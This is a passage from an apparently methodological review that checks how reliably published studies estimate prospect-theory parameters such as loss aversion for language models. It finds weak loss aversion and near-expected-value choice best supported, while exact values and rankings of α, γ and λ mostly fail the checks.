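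When there are more questions than parameters, exact probabilities also provide a stricter test of prospect theory, because sampling error can't explain a poor fit. They add little, however, when a model reasons before it answers. Its written reasoning may have settled the choice before it gives the answer letter, so that letter's probability is close to 1 even if the model would choose differently on another run. The researcher then has to sample the whole answer repeatedly to estimate the choice probability. Forbidding the reasoning would make that probability easy to read, but the fitted parameters would describe how the model chooses without reasoning.

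## Which reported estimates survive the checks

A reader who comes across a published λ, α or γ for a language model can apply six checks:

1. The estimate is not at a limit of the search.
2. The researchers estimated μ instead of fixing it.
3. For λ, the gambles include mixed ones.
4. There are more distinct, informative gambles than parameters.
5. Another reasonable specification gives a similar value.
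6. The researchers recovered known parameters from simulated choices on the same gambles.

An estimate that fails a check may still be right, but each failure leaves a specific source of error that hasn't been ruled out. The table applies the checks to estimates of λ from five studies, four of which appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (Yee and Sharma, 2026), used descriptions of investors in the prompt to make language models more or less loss averse. For that study and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, "not reported" means not reported in the main text.

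| Study | λ away from limits | μ estimated | Mixed gambles | Enough informative gambles | Similar λ in a second specification | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not for 3 of 7 models | No, fixed at 1 | Yes | Only if choices vary | Not reported | Not reported |
| Marks and Vollberg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for gambling, mostly no for stocks | Yes, for two models | Not reported |
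| Yee and Sharma | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | No, only one size of loss | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Developmental trajectories* | Doubtful for GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Decision and Gender Biases* | Doubtful | No choice rule | Yes | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |

### Estimates at the limits

Three of the seven λ values that Wang and colleagues report are at the ends of their search range: 0.010 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.000 for GPT-5-Mini. The other four are 0.570 for Mistral-7B, 1.213 for Qwen2.5-32B, 1.499 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.909 for Qwen2.5-14B.

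The fitted parameters suggest that Qwen2.5-7B chooses almost at random in the mixed gambles, so its choices there contain little information about λ. Its λ of 0.010 is therefore weak evidence that losses barely affect its choices. The fitted γ of 3.645 gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.13, which shrinks every value difference in these gambles. With these parameters, the predicted share of the riskier option, U, is between 51% and 61% in all seven mixed questions.

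A fit can look good even when its λ estimate is at a limit. Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if its average error is at most 20 percentage points and McFadden's R² is at least 0.10. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini both meet these criteria, even though their λ values are at opposite limits.

One condition in the study provides a better test. Wang and colleagues replaced percentages with verbal phrases in the questions about gains but left the mixed questions unchanged. Since λ affects only the mixed questions, its estimate should have stayed about the same. The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals.

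| Language model | λ with percentages throughout | λ with phrases in the gain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 (0.010 to 0.125) | 0.010 (0.010 to 0.117) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.570 (0.453 to 0.688) | 0.010 (0.010 to 0.132) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 (0.010 to 0.584) | 4.000 (0.010 to 4.000) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 (1.801 to 2.013) | 1.919 (1.784 to 2.070) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.213 (1.133 to 1.295) | 1.340 (1.250 to 1.423) |

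The two larger Qwen models pass this test reasonably well, but Mistral-7B's two intervals don't overlap, and Qwen2.5-7B's λ jumps from one limit to the other. The prompts included earlier decisions, so the phrases may have influenced the answers to the mixed questions. If they didn't, λ must have moved to compensate for changes in α and γ.

Qwen2.5-7B's interval for λ covers the whole allowed range in this condition and in the one with phrases in option U. In both, α is 0.010, so every gain is worth about one unit and every loss about λ units, whatever the amount. In the choice between K and U from the first section, raising λ from 0.01 to 4 lowers the predicted share of U only from 50.4% to 49.7%. The mixed questions can't determine λ when α is this low.

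The estimates that are not at the limits still depend on fixing μ at 1. For a noisy chooser with no loss aversion (λ = 1, α = 1, μ = 0.1 and no probability weighting), fixing μ at 1 lowers the estimated α to about 0.61 on the first list of gains. With α held at that value, the λ that best fits the chooser's expected choices in the mixed questions is about 1.28. Qwen2.5-32B's estimates are α = 0.598 and λ = 1.213, so its apparent mild loss aversion could come entirely from noise. A full fit would also adjust γ and might give a different λ.

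Wang and colleagues defend their design by noting that the 35 pairs come from an established experiment built to estimate these parameters, and that 256 answers per pair give narrow intervals. The first point is partly right, since λ can be recovered well from these gambles for some choosers. But the narrow intervals don't answer the objection about μ, because the bootstrap also fixes μ at 1. Wang and colleagues also warn against automatically treating a fitted parameter as a stable measure of risk preference, and they interpret the λ values of 0.010 as signs of irregular choices.

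### How large a gain offsets a £5 loss?

Marks and Vollberg's gambling task is the strongest of the five designs. Each of nine language models completed 30 sessions of 90 choices. A third of the choices were mixed, meaning the model chose between a guaranteed £0 and a gamble with equal chances of a gain or a loss. The amounts came from a grid of 20 values between £0.20 and £12.

For each model, Marks and Vollberg fitted λ, μ and separate exponents for gains and losses to the mixed choices. The λ values ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. However, choices between a coin toss and a sure £0 mainly show how large the possible gain must be for the model to accept a given possible loss. The last column of the table gives that gain for a £5 loss, calculated from the published parameters.

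| Language model | α for gains | λ | Gain that offsets a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.441 | 1.585 | £8.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.967 | 1.192 | £5.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.917 | 1.080 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 1.075 | £5.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.387 | 1.046 | £5.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.338 | 1.044 | £5.63 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.512 | 1.028 | £5.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.222 | 1.027 | £5.56 |
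| GPT-4o mini | 0.272 | 0.880 | £2.48 |

Seven of the nine models need between £5.13 and £5.63, compared with £12.57 under the 1992 human values. This is good evidence that loss aversion in these models' choices is weak, and it doesn't depend on correctly separating λ from α.

The order of the seven models is much less secure. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest λ but needs the second-largest gain to offset a loss, because its α is so low. The grid is also too coarse to rank the models with confidence. For a £5 loss, all seven thresholds fall between £5 and £6, which are adjacent gains on the grid, so consistent choosers with any of these thresholds would give the same answers.

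The highest and lowest λ belong to models whose choices mostly didn't follow payoffs. Across all choices, GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower average payoff. Llama 4 Maverick took it 32% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and 23% when it had the lower. A general readiness or reluctance to gamble would explain both patterns, but the fitted equations have no parameter for this tendency, so the fit attributes it to λ.

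The α estimates fare worse than the λ estimates. GPT-5 Nano's α of 0.512, fitted to mixed gambles, implies that an even chance of £12 or nothing is worth £3.10, so the model should prefer a sure £5. But GPT-5 Nano took the gamble in 99.9% of the choices where the gamble had the higher average payoff, including choices between gains. The fitted α therefore badly mispredicts its choices between gains.

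Marks and Vollberg also fitted a single α to all the choices for two models. GPT-5 Nano's λ changed from 1.028 to 1.005 and Kimi K2.5's from 1.046 to 1.070. Loss aversion is weak in both fits, so the main conclusion passes the fifth check for these models.

In the stock-trading task, most choices hardly varied. GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5 made identical choices when all the gambles appeared in one prompt, never buying the stock when the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The fitted λ was 1.106 (interval 1.101 to 1.115). But the closest unequal amounts on the grid were 9% and 10%, so any λ between 1 and (10/9)^α reproduces these choices. The upper limit is 1.11 if α is 1 and 1.37 if α is 3, the highest α the search allowed. Marks and Vollberg rightly put such estimates in brackets and advise readers not to cite them. They interpret only one estimate, 1.007 (interval 1.002 to 1.029), from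 Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings of how gains and losses would feel.

Their supplement examines precision but reports no recovery test. They resampled an earlier dataset and found that using the full dataset instead of their adopted sample sizes would typically reduce a parameter's standard error by about 0.5% of the parameter's value. This check would not detect an estimator that consistently returned the wrong α.

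A model-recovery test would also have been useful, to check whether the selection method picks the right theory when choices are simulated from each one. The risk-neutral equations give each option a 50% chance in every tie, so the method would probably select prospect theory even if the simulated choices came from a model that maximises the average payoff and takes the sure option in ties.

### Only one size of loss

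Yee and Sharma tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 runs for each of six investor profiles. They measured λ using 50/50 gambles to win some amount or lose $100. The rational profile gave a λ of 1.12, and they reported a baseline λ between 1.12 and 1.90 for the models. A loss-averse profile raised λ to 3.00.

Because the loss is always $100, the choices show only the gain at which a model starts to accept the gamble. If that gain is $300, λ is 3.00 when α is 1, but 2.63 when α is 0.88 and 1.73 when α is 0.5. A chooser with λ = 1 who wants an extra $200 before accepting any gamble would also start to accept at $300. Varying the size of the loss would help separate these explanations.

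The loss-averse profile describes an investor who focuses on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful, so the λ of 3.00 shows that the models can follow this description. Yee and Sharma would accept much of this, since they treat language models as measuring instruments and the profiles as experimental treatments. Their approach requires a profile to change the intended parameter reliably.

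Three kinds of evidence support the reported estimates of loss aversion (λ). The estimates were stable at sampling temperatures up to 0.7, with a standard deviation below 15% of the mean, but became much noisier at 1.0. Random halves of the data led to the same conclusion about whether λ could reach human levels. The λ estimated from gambles also correlated at 0.42 with the tendency to sell winning investments sooner than losing ones.

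The measure of the acceptance threshold is reassuringly stable, but that doesn't separate λ from general reluctance. The correlation is weaker support than it looks because Yee and Sharma calculated it across all the profiles together. A profile that makes a model cautious in both tasks would produce a correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each profile. Yee and Sharma also classify λ as strongly validated, which they define as within 20% of the human benchmark, but their λ of 3.00 is a third higher than the benchmark of 2.25. The benchmark does lie within the range of λ they could induce.

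Stronger prompts can make λ impossible to estimate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to simulate fear, and the model rejected every mixed gamble. Any sufficiently high λ fits such answers, so they called λ unidentifiable. To draw a line on their graph, they used a value slightly above the largest gain-to-loss ratio the model had rejected. That value is a lower bound on the threshold for accepting a gamble and shouldn't be compared with estimates of λ.

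Tak and colleagues also induced fear by changing the model's internal activity directly. The effect appeared in their regression's term for general reluctance, meaning that the model accepted a possible loss of any size only when offered an extra gain. Without that term, the effect could have looked like a higher λ.

### Does loss aversion fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1?

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through 30 sessions of 90 choices each and fitted every session separately. The fitted λ fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1, while μ rose with each version. The paper interprets the fall in λ as loss aversion progressively disappearing and the rise in μ as decisions becoming less noisy.

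The design can separate λ from μ in principle. In 30 of the choices, the model chose between a sure 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning G points and losing kG points, where G was 40, 45 or 75 and k ranged from 0.2 to 2. A consistent chooser accepts the gamble as long as k is below λ^(−1/α). The value of k at which acceptance stops therefore identifies λ for a given α, and the sharpness of the change identifies μ.

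These gambles narrow down λ particularly well when it is near 1. If α is 1, a chooser who consistently picks the option with the higher average payoff must have a λ between 0.91 and 1.12. The Tanaka lists leave a much wider range for the same chooser.

The value of 0.57 is still doubtful because the search did not allow λ below 0.5. If 0.57 is the average of the 30 sessions, at most four of them could have had a λ of 1 or more, and at least half must have been below 0.64. Estimates this close to the lower limit suggest that some were at it, so the average partly reflects the limit.

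Other patterns in the choices may also have lowered λ, since less consistent answers to the questions about losses can have that effect. The fitted equations have separate terms for a general readiness to gamble on gains and on losses but none for mixed gambles, so if GPT-4.1 were simply more willing to accept mixed gambles, the fit would have to reflect that in λ too.

The researchers attribute the fall in λ to more symmetric calculation of gains and losses. That would explain a fall to 1, but not to 0.57. With α = 1, a λ of 0.57 means accepting an even chance of winning 40 or losing 54, which a model that chooses by expected value would reject.

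The raw choices give similar but weaker evidence. In the mixed choices, each newer version gambled more often than the one before, which is consistent with falling loss aversion. But lower noise could produce part of this rise. A chooser with no loss aversion accepts about 50% of these gambles if it answers at random and 65% if it always follows average payoffs. Rates well below 50% for GPT-3.5 or well above 65% for GPT-4.1 would be better evidence of a change in attitude. The paper gives the order of the rates in its text but shows the rates themselves only in a graph.

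In choices between gains, gambling showed no steady trend across versions. GPT-4.1 gambled most, followed by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled less. The instructions also told the models to maximise their total points, so newer versions may have followed the instructions better without having a different attitude to losses.

The size of the rise in μ is also hard to interpret, because it depends on α. The differences in α between versions were not statistically significant, but even a small difference can change μ considerably. For amounts near 50, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 requires raising μ by about 70% to keep the model equally sensitive to a one-point difference. The checks support the greater willingness to accept mixed gambles, but not the size of the fall in λ.

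### A λ of 1.54 without loss aversion

The gambling experiment in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (November 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B. The paper reports 56 gambles, each repeated 100 times, but its description implies 63 (28 about gains, 28 about losses and seven mixed). The fit used certainty equivalents, so it had no μ parameter.

The baseline estimates were α = 1.062 for gains, α = 0.932 for losses and λ = 1.542. According to the paper, a gain must be about 1.5 times as large as the loss for the model to break even. That would be true if the exponents and probability weights were the same for gains and losses. With the published parameters, a gamble with an even chance of losing 100 breaks even when the possible gain is only about 83, so losses count for less than gains at this stake even though λ is well above 1.

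The prompts with a male or female identity gave stranger results. For both, λ was 0.800, α for losses was 0.600 and γ for losses was 0.700. With these parameters, the model would accept an even chance of winning 10 or losing 100. Because the estimates are round numbers and identical in two separate fits, they may be starting values or limits of the search, but the main text does not report what those were.

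The paper concludes that gender labels don't affect the model's preferences in this task, because the male and female estimates are almost the same. But λ fell by nearly half, from above 1 under the neutral prompt to below 1 under either identity. Either giving the model an identity changed its choices substantially, or the fit was unstable. Comparing the certainty equivalents for the mixed gambles across prompts would show which, without relying on λ.

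### What holds without unique parameters

The best-supported finding is that recent models with no assigned character show weak loss aversion in their choices. In Marks and Vollberg's study, a gain of only slightly more than £5 offset a £5 loss for most models. Tak and colleagues found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned without any emotional prompt. Yee and Sharma's rational profile is consistent with this, although asking a model to act as an analytical investor makes that result more likely.

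The finding does not hold for every model or prompt. Older models sometimes behaved very differently, as Claude 3 Opus did in Jia and colleagues' lists, and a prompt can make a model refuse every mixed gamble.

There is also good evidence that reasoning models choose closer to expected value (the average payoff). Tak and colleagues found that written reasoning made models' choices more consistent with four basic axioms of rational choice and moved them towards the option with the higher average payoff. Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure amount. Ge and colleagues found a similar difference between reasoning and conversational models. It appears in the models' raw choices, so it doesn't depend on which of the paper's two solutions is right.

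Five of Marks and Vollberg's models also followed average payoffs closely: Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano. They gambled in 94% to 99.9% of the choices where gambling paid more on average, and in 0.2% to 10% of those where it paid less. These figures can be calculated without a value function or weighting function. They apply to gambles with stated probabilities, and models may behave differently when the probabilities are unknown. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a known 50% chance and an unknown one, it was strongly averse to the unknown one.

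### Exact values and rankings

Exact values of α and γ mostly fail the checks. Marks and Vollberg's estimates of α for gains range from 0.222 to 0.967, even though most of their models needed almost the same gain to offset a loss. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3 had α values of 0.338 and 0.917, yet both chose the option with the higher average payoff more than 90% of the time when the averages differed.

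The estimates of probability weighting are no more secure. Wang and colleagues' γ ranges from 0.577 to 3.645, and in the mixed gambles it can reflect the effect of the missing μ. Yee and Sharma measured weighting by preferences for rare large payoffs and found a reliability of 0.62 across repeated measurements, below the usual standard.

Tak and colleagues reported nearly undistorted probabilities and an α of about 1 for Qwen3-4B without emotional prompts. Their gambles over gains had a single prize, so the certainty equivalents can't separate curvature from probability weighting. The answers show only that the model valued these gambles at about their average payoff.

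Rankings of models by α or γ have the same problems, and rankings by λ can also change when we calculate the gain a model actually requires. Large differences in behaviour are still informative. For example, we can see from choice rates that GPT-4o mini clearly accepts more gambles than Llama 4 Maverick, without attributing the difference to λ.

Hartley and colleagues' estimates for models without a personality prompt are the main ones that survive the checks, because they come from a set of gambles varied enough to rule out most other parameter values.
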